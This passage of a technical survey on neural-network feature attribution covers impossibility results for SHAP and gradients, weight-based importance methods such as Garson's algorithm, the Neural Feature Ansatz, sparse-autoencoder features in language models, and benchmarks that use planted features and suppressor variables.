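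This result does not cover several methods. The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds on sufficiently local questions. At x = 1, the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, a distinction that the complete methods missed. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the case of conditional SHAP open. LIME's scores need not add up to the difference from a baseline, as the bicycle workshop showed. The result also does not cover *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of a language model. The method uses only comparisons between scores, so adding the same number to all of them changes their sum and nothing else. Its scores therefore cannot be complete, and they are not linear either. Showing that the method fails would require some other argument, but this is not evidence that it works.

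Attributions can be unreliable even when the function is simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, a setting it calls the "polar opposite" of Bilodeau's assumption. The workshop example illustrates the problem. Separate scores for frames and wheels cannot add up to the right output for each part alone and for both together, but one score for the two as a group can give the right output. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes using such grouped scores and says that Bilodeau and colleagues, by contrast, offer only negative results, which overlooks their guarantee for direct queries.

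### How much an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take a broader approach that does not depend on completeness or linearity. They ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. Given what the person already knows about the model, it could be any of a set of functions. The observed prediction narrows this set to the functions that make that prediction at this input, and the explanation narrows it further to those that would also receive that explanation. The explanation is uninformative if, on a random sample of other inputs, the remaining functions can still produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation.

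By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the person knows only that the function is differentiable. Given any finite sample of other inputs, one can change the function very close to the input to give it any gradient there, without changing its values at the sampled points. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't solve this, but also limiting how fast the gradient can change does, because the slope at the input then constrains the function nearby. This fits with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that the gradient can be used to answer questions about the function over a small enough range. Without a limit on how fast the gradient changes, though, nobody knows how small that range has to be.

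Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for marginal SHAP on decision trees. The scores are uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep, but informative if their depth has a known limit. For sums of one deep tree per feature, SHAP recovers each feature's own contribution exactly, relative to its average, but is still uninformative. So an explanation can be entirely correct about one input without giving any information about the predictions for others. The general conclusion also holds for explanations of any finite number of inputs.

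These results are less bleak than they may sound for someone with a particular trained network, because the network's fixed size limits its complexity. But an explanation counts as informative even if it constrains predictions only in a tiny region around the input, which may be of no practical use. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying explanations together with facts about the model's stability, such as how quickly its gradient can change.

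### Scores as advice

A rejected loan applicant may want the scores to show what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call a method *recourse sensitive* if its scores always do so. The applicant can move from the present input x to other inputs within some distance δ, and some of these may improve the outcome enough. Whenever at least one does, the scores, read as a direction, must point to such an input y:

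scores at x = α × (y − x), for some α > 0

If no input within reach is good enough, the scores can be anything. Fokkema and colleagues also consider robustness, which they define as continuity. The scores must not jump as x changes gradually, so that similar applicants get similar advice.

For some continuous models, no attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive, meaning that its scores point in a direction that achieves the desired change whenever one exists. Leaving aside trivial cases, there is such a model for any measure of success that depends only on the outputs before and after the change. The function x² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. If x is below −0.75, only moving left works, so the score must be negative. If x is above 0.75, only moving right works, so the score must be positive. In between, both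 directions work and the score may have either sign, but it may not be 0, because a score of 0 gives no direction. A continuous score cannot go from negative to positive without passing through 0.

The paper's main illustration is a program that rejects photos with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected photo, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods each gave every pixel the same score. Changing the pixels according to these scores would brighten or darken the whole picture evenly, or leave it unchanged, so the contrast would stay the same, whereas darkening only the background would have made the photo acceptable.

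This theorem applies to every attribution method, including those that Bilodeau's does not cover, but only some models cause the conflict. If the applicant can change any feature, and every mixture of two acceptable inputs is also acceptable, then an attribution that points to the nearest acceptable input is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but Fokkema and colleagues expect most models used in practice to cause the conflict. They would give up continuity first, because the purpose of recourse is to give advice that works. Reporting every direction that works, instead of choosing one, also avoids the conflict.

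### Rankings of collinear features

The results so far concern a single network. A different problem appears when several networks fit the same data equally well. Take again the houses for which a second column always repeats whether there is a garage, and consider three networks:

f(x1, x2) = x1

f(x1, x2) = x2

f(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2) / 2

The three networks make the same prediction for every house that can occur. For a house with a garage, their marginal SHAP scores are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). The scores differ because they also depend on impossible inputs, where the networks disagree. Günther and colleagues prove a more general version for two features that are always equal. Within a simple class of step functions whose average output is zero, marginal SHAP scores are uninformative about predictions on the actual data.

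Caraker and colleagues turn this kind of disagreement into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a network if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that network.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for all the networks under consideration.
- It is *complete* if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

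Completeness here is unrelated to whether scores add up, according to a footnote in the paper. A ranking can also be faithful in this sense to scores that misrepresent the network.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for every two features in a collinear group, some network scores one higher and another network scores the other higher. Caraker and colleagues call this condition the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses contradict one another. The garage columns serve as a proof. A ranking faithful to the network x1 puts the first column on top, and a ranking faithful to x2 puts the second on top. A stable ranking has to be the same for both networks, so it cannot be faithful to both, and a complete ranking cannot avoid the conflict by leaving the columns tied. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer in the formal language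 Lean.

The argument is short because the condition already assumes most of what must be proved, and correlation alone does not guarantee that condition. It does hold if the two features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the weights that any trained network applies to the two columns then gives an equally accurate network with the two scores exchanged, though this makes no difference if the scores were equal. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues claim the result only for cases where training makes one feature in the group dominant.

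Rankings can become stable when the features have different effects. In one of the paper's simulations, with a correlation of 0.5, two retrained models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders half the time when the features were equally important, and never once their effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.99, the models still disagreed 48% of the time when the effects differed by 1. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, they disagreed 48% of the time in this simulation but never in another from the same paper. The point at which a ranking becomes reliable is therefore uncertain, even for simulated data.

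Their remedy, which they call DASH, is to give up completeness. It trains many models that differ in their random seeds, computes the average absolute SHAP values for each, and averages these across the models. If half the garage networks use x1 and half use x2, both columns get 0.25 and the ranking reports a tie. With real models the averages are almost never exactly equal, so a statistical test decides which gaps are too small to count. For features that do differ in importance, the number of models needed to keep the chance of a wrong order at 5% is about

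2.71 × (noise / gap)²

where the gap is the average difference between the two scores and the noise is its standard deviation from one model to the next. If the gap is half as large as the noise, 11 models are enough. For one pair of measurements in a breast cancer dataset, where the gap is 0.15 times the noise, it takes about 120.

Scores averaged over many models no longer describe the one in use. For any fixed network, sorting the features by score gives a ranking that is faithful to it and, unless two scores are equal, complete. The theorem applies only when someone expects the same ranking to hold for other networks. Its formal condition does not require those networks to be equally accurate, though disagreement with an inaccurate network would not be a concern. Caraker and colleagues accept that someone debugging a deployed model may need that model's own scores, and they recommend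 adding a warning about instability.

Income and the debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated, so the reason a lender gives a rejected applicant could depend on the random seed used to train the lending model. Likewise, an estate agent whose network computes x1 would be wrong to conclude that the first garage column is more valuable to collect than the second. The agent could drop either column, but not both, before training a new network.

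## Evidence from the weights themselves

Most of the attribution methods described so far compute their scores from a network's outputs or gradients. An older approach looks for large weights instead, by analogy with linear models. In a linear model whose features share a common scale, the largest coefficient belongs to the most influential feature. The size of a single weight in a network means little, however, because many different sets of weights compute the same function.

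### One function, many sets of weights

Neuron 1 of the house-price network adds 3 × ReLU(area − 5 × distance − 40) to the price. If we multiply everything inside the ReLU by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, we get

0.3 × ReLU(10 × area − 50 × distance − 400)

The two expressions are equal for every house, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Yet the weight on floor area is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. Swapping neurons 1 and 2, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves every price unchanged. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), reordering preserves a network's output with any activation function, but rescaling does not preserve it with sigmoid or tanh, which level off at both ends.

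*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists further changes that don't affect the outputs. One can add a neuron with any incoming weights if its outgoing weight is zero, or split a neuron into two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. One can also change the weights on the input features in any direction in which the data never vary. For example, the two garage columns are always equal, so weights of 1 and 0 have the same effect on every real house as weights of 101 and −100, although the second pair makes the network look heavily reliant on both columns.

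*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that when reordering neurons and rescaling their weights are the only changes that preserve a ReLU network's outputs, its weights can often be reconstructed from those outputs, up to those two changes. So it makes sense to look for quantities that neither change affects. One is the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. If the incoming weight rises from 1 to 10 and the outgoing weight falls from 3 to 0.3, the product is still 3. Two well-known methods for ranking features start from such products.

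### Garson's algorithm and connection weights

G. D. Garson published the first of these methods in 1991. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, describe its steps for a network with one hidden layer:

1. For each feature and each hidden neuron, multiply the incoming weight by the outgoing weight and ignore the sign.
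2. Divide each product by the total for that neuron, so that every neuron's shares add up to 1.
3. Add up each feature's shares over all the neurons, and divide by the grand total.

In the house-price network, both neurons have a weight of size 1 on area and 5 on distance. Area therefore gets 17% of the importance and distance 83%. If the agent measured distance in metres, the weights on distance would shrink to 0.005 and area would get 99.5%, so the percentages are meaningful only when the features share a common scale.

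The division in the second step cancels each neuron's outgoing weight, because that weight appears in all of the neuron's products. A chemistry paper, *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, prints the simplified formula, which doesn't contain the outgoing weights. A neuron that barely affects the output then counts as much as one that dominates it. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses another version, which multiplies each share by the outgoing weight after the division. This solves that problem, but with ReLU neurons the result changes when someone rescales a neuron. The Garson importances reported in two papers may therefore be different quantities, as with SHAP values.

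Kingston and colleagues point out a problem with ignoring signs. If a feature raises the output through one neuron and lowers it through another, the two effects should offset each other, but Garson's algorithm adds them. The connection-weight method keeps the signs:

score of feature i = Σ (weight from feature i to neuron × weight from neuron to output)

For area this gives 1 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 1, and for distance −5 × 3 + 5 × (−2) = −25. These are the coefficients of the linear model left when the ReLUs are removed from the network. The method in effect treats every neuron as always on, which is correct for house B, where both neurons are on, but wrong for house A, where neuron 2 is off.

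The connection-weight score is at least unaffected by most of the changes that leave the outputs alone:

| Change to the network | Garson, outgoing weights cancelled | Garson, outgoing weights kept | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescale a ReLU neuron | Same | Can change | Same |
| Add a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero | Can change | Same | Same |
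| Split a neuron into two halves | Can change | Same | Same |
| Shift weight between two identical columns | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The connection weights method also did best in a well-known simulation. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the true importance of each variable. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated data with known relationships so they could compare each method's ranking with the true one. The similarity between the two rankings averaged 0.92 for connection weights (1 would be a perfect match) and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the variables correctly. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

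This is good evidence against Garson's algorithm, but success on one family of simulated relationships doesn't carry over to all others. Suppose x is the outdoor temperature relative to a mild day, and a network predicts electricity demand, which rises in both hot and cold weather:

ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−2x) = 2|x|

The connection-weight score of x is 2 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 0, even though the output depends only on x. In a larger network, x would rank below any feature with a nonzero score, however strongly it affected demand. Garson's algorithm ignores signs, so it would not give x a score of zero.

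Kingston and colleagues showed how hard it can be to interpret the weights even when the true relationship is linear. They generated a series in which each value depends on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus random noise. They gave a network the previous 15 values as inputs. To decide which inputs mattered, they shuffled the targets, retrained the network many times, and kept an input only if its connection weight exceeded 95% of those from the shuffled data. After several rounds of pruning, the three correct inputs remained, with connection weights of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56.

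A network from an earlier round still had all 15 inputs. Its largest connection weights, about 3.5 each, belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps back, which play no part in the true relationship. Yet its error was 0.542, slightly lower than the pruned network's 0.544. Kingston and colleagues conclude that a low error doesn't show that a network has found the right relationship. The weights are also in doubt, because the two networks' outputs nearly coincided when plotted. The outputs should have looked different if the two irrelevant inputs had affected the predictions as much as their weights suggest.

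Researchers still use Garson's method, partly because it requires no further training. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* uses it to rank the inputs of a network that models happiness. In *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, a network estimates the concentrations of two chemicals from two electrical currents, and the method ranks each chemical's own current as the most important input for estimating its concentration. This ranking is plausible, but getting an obvious case right does not show that the method works where the answer is unknown.

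### How training inputs enter the weights

The weights are also a record of training, so one might hope to read from them which features shaped them. For the first layer, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a weight carries feature x into a neuron. A small change in the weight changes the neuron's sum by x times as much. The gradient of the loss for that weight is therefore x times an error signal, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's sum. This gives the update

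new weight = old weight − learning rate × error signal × x

In the earlier training step for house A, neuron 1's error signal was twice the prediction error times the outgoing weight, or 2 × (−10) × 3 = −60. This raised the weight on area by 0.048 and the weight on distance by 0.0012. The area weight moved 40 times as far only because area was recorded as 80 square metres and distance as 2 kilometres. If distance had been recorded in metres, its weight would have moved 25 times as far as the area weight. The choice of units affects what a network learns, which is one reason people usually put columns on a common scale before training.

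Adding up all the steps, with one example per step, gives

final weight = starting weight − learning rate × Σ (error signal × x)

The weights leading into a neuron are their starting values plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, derives the same form for a linear model whose weights all start at zero, so only the weighted sum remains.

Under the formula, if a table has a column for swimming pools but no house in the training set has one, x is always 0 and the weights on that column keep their random starting values. If two garage columns are identical, their weights into a neuron receive the same update at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, the first will still be 0.4 larger when training ends. The random seed alone determines which column has the larger weight in that neuron.

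For columns that do vary, the formula is of limited help because each error signal depends on all the other weights. If neuron 1's outgoing weight had been −3 instead of 3, with the same prediction error, house A would have pushed the weight on area down instead of up. That outgoing weight resulted from earlier updates from other houses. A house therefore has no fixed contribution that can be read from the final weights. Training-data attribution estimates how the network would differ without that house.

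Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of this process. The first is sensitivity to the starting weights. They cite experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in which test errors differed by up to 12% depending on the range the starting weights were drawn from. In another experiment they cite, a network learned its task when its starting weights were drawn one way and failed to learn at all when they were drawn another way. The second property is the feedback between the weights and their updates, mentioned earlier. The third is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. Bengio and colleagues trained a network on simple shapes, such as squares and circles, before more varied ones, and its final performance depended on when they switched.

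Stein and Raidl argue that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". Their examples mostly concern how quickly and how well networks learn, and don't show that the networks came to rely on different features. They acknowledge that researchers with full access have a complete description of the process, and lack only a way to predict its results without running it. The finished weights could still contain simpler regularities, and Stein and Raidl suggest looking for a coarser level of description.

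### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose such a regularity, which they call the Neural Feature Ansatz. (An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer.) For the first layer of a trained network, it is

WᵀW ≈ constant × average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs

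Here W is the table of first-layer weights, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input feature, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input features. Both sides are square tables with a row and a column for each feature. The diagonal entry for a feature on the left is the sum of its squared first-layer weights. On the right, in the *average gradient outer product*, it is the feature's average squared gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that feature. The other entries describe whether two features feed the same neurons, on the left, and whether the output responds to them together, on the right.

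If the ansatz holds, the features with large weights are the ones to which the output is most sensitive across the dataset, so we can come close to identifying which features a network relies on by looking at its weights. The same applies to later layers, with learned features in place of input features.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. Two of their choices favoured a match: they started the first-layer weights near zero, and they subtracted the starting weights before calculating WᵀW. The test was still broad, because it covered many datasets that nobody had designed for this purpose.

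Their most striking example is a network that detects lipstick in photographs of celebrities. It classified 90.79% of the test images correctly, but the largest diagonal entries of WᵀW belonged to pixels around the eyes. To check this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, and accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22 points. This may be because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. The comparison isn't quite even, because they used the average gradient outer product to choose which eye pixels to replace, and so targeted pixels to which the network was known to be sensitive. The small loss from changing the lips is still hard to reconcile with a network that relies mainly on lips.

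The weights also showed when a network began to use a feature. In a dataset of 500 aeroplane images and 53 truck images, a star in the corner of each image was white or black depending on the class. The network soon classified nearly all the training images correctly, but its test accuracy stayed at about 80%. As training continued, the weights on the star's pixels grew, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

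In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the 2% of pixels with the largest diagonal entries and trained new networks on them. Accuracy rose in many cases, which suggests that the weights could help in choosing features. This selection needs care because it can remove relevant features. If a lipstick detector relied mainly on pixels outside the lips, a new detector trained only on those pixels would be even less likely to use the lips.

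### Why the ansatz holds only for trained networks

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes WᵀW but not the function. In the house-price network, the diagonal entries are 1² + 1² = 2 for area and 5² + 5² = 50 for distance. Multiplying neuron 1's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes these entries to 101 and 2,525. The input gradients stay the same because the function does. The ansatz therefore cannot hold for every network that computes a given function, and where it does hold, training must be responsible.

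Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain how the two sides of the ansatz come to match. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to the input features is Wᵀ times its gradient with respect to the neurons' sums. The error signals that update W are multiples of this second gradient, so both sides of the ansatz depend on it. In one trained network, the correlation between the two sides was 0.93. It dropped to 0.53 when they replaced the table of gradients at the neurons with one that had the same overall strengths but random directions. The match also tends to be weaker when training starts with large weights, because these need not line up with the gradients. The changes in the weights during training match better than the weights themselves.

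Mathematicians have proved modified versions of the ansatz for some simple networks. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) show in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that, for networks of L layers without activation functions, WᵀW equals the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L if adjacent layers start with matching weights. If they don't, the two quantities approach each other over time when training uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

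With activation functions, the ansatz can fail even for a network that fits the data perfectly. Tansley and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. Each neuron takes only one feature as input, so the entry for the pair in WᵀW is 0. But both neurons are active for a quarter of the inputs, so the same entry in the average gradient outer product is positive, and no power of one table is proportional to the other. Adding a third neuron that takes both features as input makes the ansatz hold exactly, even if its outgoing weight is zero and it has no effect on the output. This failure wouldn't affect a ranking of the features, since both tables give x1 and x2 equal scores.

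Another of their examples is more troubling for feature rankings. In the function

f(x1, x2) = cos(100 × x1) / 10 + x2

x1 can raise or lower the output by at most 0.1. Because the cosine oscillates so quickly, however, the average squared gradient is about 50 for x1 and 1 for x2. Even if the weights matched the gradients perfectly, they would put the less useful feature far ahead. A network that used only x2 would predict almost as well.

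Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the ansatz with an exact formula for networks trained with weight decay. Once training has converged, the pull of the data on each weight balances the pull of weight decay towards zero. For a first-layer weight, this gives

weight = −1 / (n × λ) × Σ (error signal × x)

where the sum runs over the n training examples and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The starting weight has disappeared from the formula. It follows that the squared first-layer weights of a feature add up to

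−(1/λ) × average of (gradient of the loss for the feature × value of the feature)

This is the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, as in the simplest attribution methods, but applied to the loss and averaged over the training set. It links the weights to the training data without approximation. But it uses the finished network's error signals, so it describes which examples keep the weights where they are, not how they got there. Networks that started differently can also end with different weights that all satisfy the formula. In tests on the image dataset CIFAR-10, the two sides of the formula for WᵀW were only weakly correlated for most of training and matched closely only near the end.

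To show how badly the ansatz can fail, Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a dataset with the target 0.02 × x1 × x2 + x3 × x4. All but about 1 in 100,000 inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the output responds slightly to x1 and x2 but not to x3 or x4, since changing x3 or x4 alone leaves their product at 0. The average gradient outer product therefore points to x1 and x2. The trained network's largest weights, however, were on x3 and x4, which it needed to fit the rare inputs. The similarity between WᵀW and the average gradient outer product was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the exact formula. The example is artificial, but a handful of rare, expensive houses could likewise account for most of the weights while the network's typical predictions depend on other features.

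One can also test the idea behind the ansatz without a neural network. A kernel machine predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a version that calculates its average gradient outer product, uses it to give more weight to the features that matter most, and repeats. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran it on 120 tabular datasets, it averaged 85.1% accuracy, against 83.7% for a kernel machine without reweighting. The gain is modest, but it shows that the gradients help identify which features to emphasize. Pasternak found that such machines did worse than neural networks on arithmetic problems with wrong labels or unevenly sampled data, although changing the training labels closed some or all of the gap.

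### Learned features and circuits in language models

The columns of a first-layer weight table correspond to features that have names, such as floor area. In later layers the columns correspond to neurons, and a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe what happens in these layers. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of a layer as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

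activity ≈ z₁ × pattern 1 + z₂ × pattern 2 + …

For any given text, most of the z values are zero. The patterns are learned features, and many have a recognizable meaning. A headline about a Wimbledon final might activate one feature for tennis and another for events in England. Researchers also look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a task together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. Researchers have found circuits for narrow tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence or identifying who receives something in a sentence, and by mid-2024 they were extracting learned features from models with billions of weights. The survey also lists recurring problems with sparse autoencoders. Some learned features never activate, some duplicate others, and the set of features can change with the random seed. Barez and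 colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

Some evidence suggests that the dictionaries are not just products of chance. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on two large models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features also appeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older statistical method. Much of what sparse autoencoders find is therefore stable, but the features still depend considerably on the training texts and the size of the dictionary.

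Even with a stable dictionary, researchers must also trace the tennis feature back to the words that activated it, which requires another attribution, and test whether it affected the answer by changing it and observing the result. They usually name a learned feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which does neither. As of late 2026, this work can describe many intermediate patterns in a language model, but it does not list the input features that shaped the weights.

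In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores can supply the second link. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, and a dictionary of 32,768 learned features from one of its layers. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and scored the features with SHAP and other methods. For comparison, they changed 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

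For the neural classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP's correlation with the size of the effects was 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural one. Its correlation with their direction, meaning whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", was close enough to zero to be chance. The linear classifier's weights did better on direction, at 0.41, but gave little indication of size. The disagreement may partly arise because the scores explain the classifiers, which need not use the learned features as GPT-2 does. Even so, the results show that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace changing the network and measuring the effect.

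Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the attribution scores ranked a learned feature whose activity had changed above one with unchanged activity about 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, barely better than guessing. Putting the word back and running the model again is a safer way to find out whether a missing word changed a prediction.

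## Controlled tests of attribution scores

Xie and Al-Moubayed knew the correct answer for the sentences they edited. Other researchers build entire datasets this way, so that before they score a network, they know which features it has to use. Olden and colleagues did this for connection weights in a simulation.

### Simulated tables

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated tables of data from formulas of the form

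target = β₁ × g(x1) + β₂ × g(x2) + … + random noise

where each β sets the strength of a feature's effect and g sets its shape, such as a straight line or a function with jumps. They trained neural networks on the tables and used each attribution method to score the features of 1,000 new rows. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between its scores and its true effects, β × g(x). They repeated the whole procedure 200 times.

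Integrated Gradients with the column averages as its baseline tracked the true effects closely, as did versions of SHAP designed for neural networks. Strong effects were easier to track than weak ones. For continuous features, the plain gradient's correlation with the true effects was around zero, but even a correct gradient can have this result. If the target rises by 3 for every unit of x, the true effect is 3x, which varies from row to row, while the gradient is 3 in every row.

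In another test, only 10 of 20 features affected the target, and the task was to identify those 10. The plain gradient was almost perfect for linear effects and for categorical features. Integrated Gradients did noticeably worse than the SHAP methods, even with column averages as its baseline. One reason is that a feature close to its average in a given row gets a score near zero, however much it matters in other rows. An estate agent who wants to find useless columns would learn more from this test than from the correlations.

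Methods that compare each feature with zero did worse when the columns kept their original scales, especially if the effects were non-linear. Shifting every column to an average of zero removed much of the problem, as did using the column averages as the baseline where the method allowed it.

These simulations were a favourable setting because the columns were independent and their effects were additive. They provide little evidence about how the methods perform on collinear features or features that work only in combination. Adding a constant to a feature's scores also does not change the correlation, so two methods can both have high correlations while ranking the features of a particular row differently.

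### Planted features in images, text and sound

Nobody can list everything that a network might use in real photographs. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, got around this by making the original photographs useless for prediction. They took pictures of two similar bird species and gave each picture a random label. Then they altered part of every picture that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness. A network that does much better than chance on new pictures must be using the alteration.

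Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the attribution for these networks should fall within the altered region. SHAP came closest of the five methods tested, with an average of 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would have averaged 40%. The methods found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. SHAP also did better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, which people are most likely to miss without help.

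Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. The network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. Its attention mechanism gives each word a weight when combining the words, and people sometimes read these weights as measures of importance. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the weights gave almost no sign that the predictions depended on the articles.

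A later test with sound went better. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough to every recording labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech. They measured performance by AUC, here the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen "happy" recording above a randomly chosen other one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.761 when they trained the network on the original recordings and 0.943 when they trained it on the recordings with coughs added, so it had evidently learned to use the coughs.

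To explain a prediction, they followed LIME's procedure on about 3,000 copies of the recording, each with random stretches silenced, but fitted a random forest instead of a linear model. The scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. A developer who listened to the highest-scoring moments would probably have noticed the problem.

The random forest also did better than linear regression and SHAP in the benchmark's five other tasks, which suggests that the networks combined different moments of a recording in ways that a linear model does not capture. Every method was almost perfect at one task, detecting the word "little". But a cough or a word is short, distinct and immediately recognizable to a person, so the results for faint alterations in photographs are a better guide to what happens when the planted feature is hard to notice.

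Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real network, by training another network that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. The estate agent could do this by giving the houses random prices, adding a column from which the new price can be worked out, and training a network on the result. If the method doesn't score that column far above floor area, there is little reason to trust its scores for the real network.

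### Suppressor variables

Some features improve predictions even though they predict nothing by themselves. Suppose a haulier wants to work out the weight of a lorry's cargo from x1, the weight of the loaded lorry, and x2, the weight of the same lorry when empty. The cargo is the signal, the lorry's own weight is the noise, and

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best predictor is x1 − x2. Here are four lorries, with weights in tonnes:

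| Lorry | Cargo | x1 (loaded) | x2 (empty) | x1 − x2 | Best prediction from x1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The light and heavy lorries both carry 3 tonnes on average, so empty weight (x2) alone does not help predict the load. The mean squared error is 1 with no features or with x2 alone, 0.5 with x1 alone, and 0 with both features. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

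Attribution methods give x2 a lot of credit. The prediction for lorry C is 1 tonne below average. Marginal SHAP gives x1 a score of 0, because the lorry's loaded weight, 12 tonnes, is average, and gives x2 the whole −1. Conditional SHAP gives each feature −0.5. Shuffling the x2 column raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2 on average, and shuffling x1 raises it to 4.

The noise in the two features doesn't have to be identical. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the best linear classifier when only x1 contains the signal and the noise in x1 and x2 has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The ratio of the weights is

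weight of x2 / weight of x1 = −c × s₁ / s₂

With a correlation c of 0.8 and three times as much noise in x1 as in x2, the useless-looking feature x2 gets a weight 2.4 times as large as the informative feature x1. Wilming and colleagues also derived formulas for several attribution methods, including permutation importance, and most of these methods assign importance to x2 whenever c is not zero. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported the problem in experiments, where many popular methods performed poorly on simulated data that contained suppressors.

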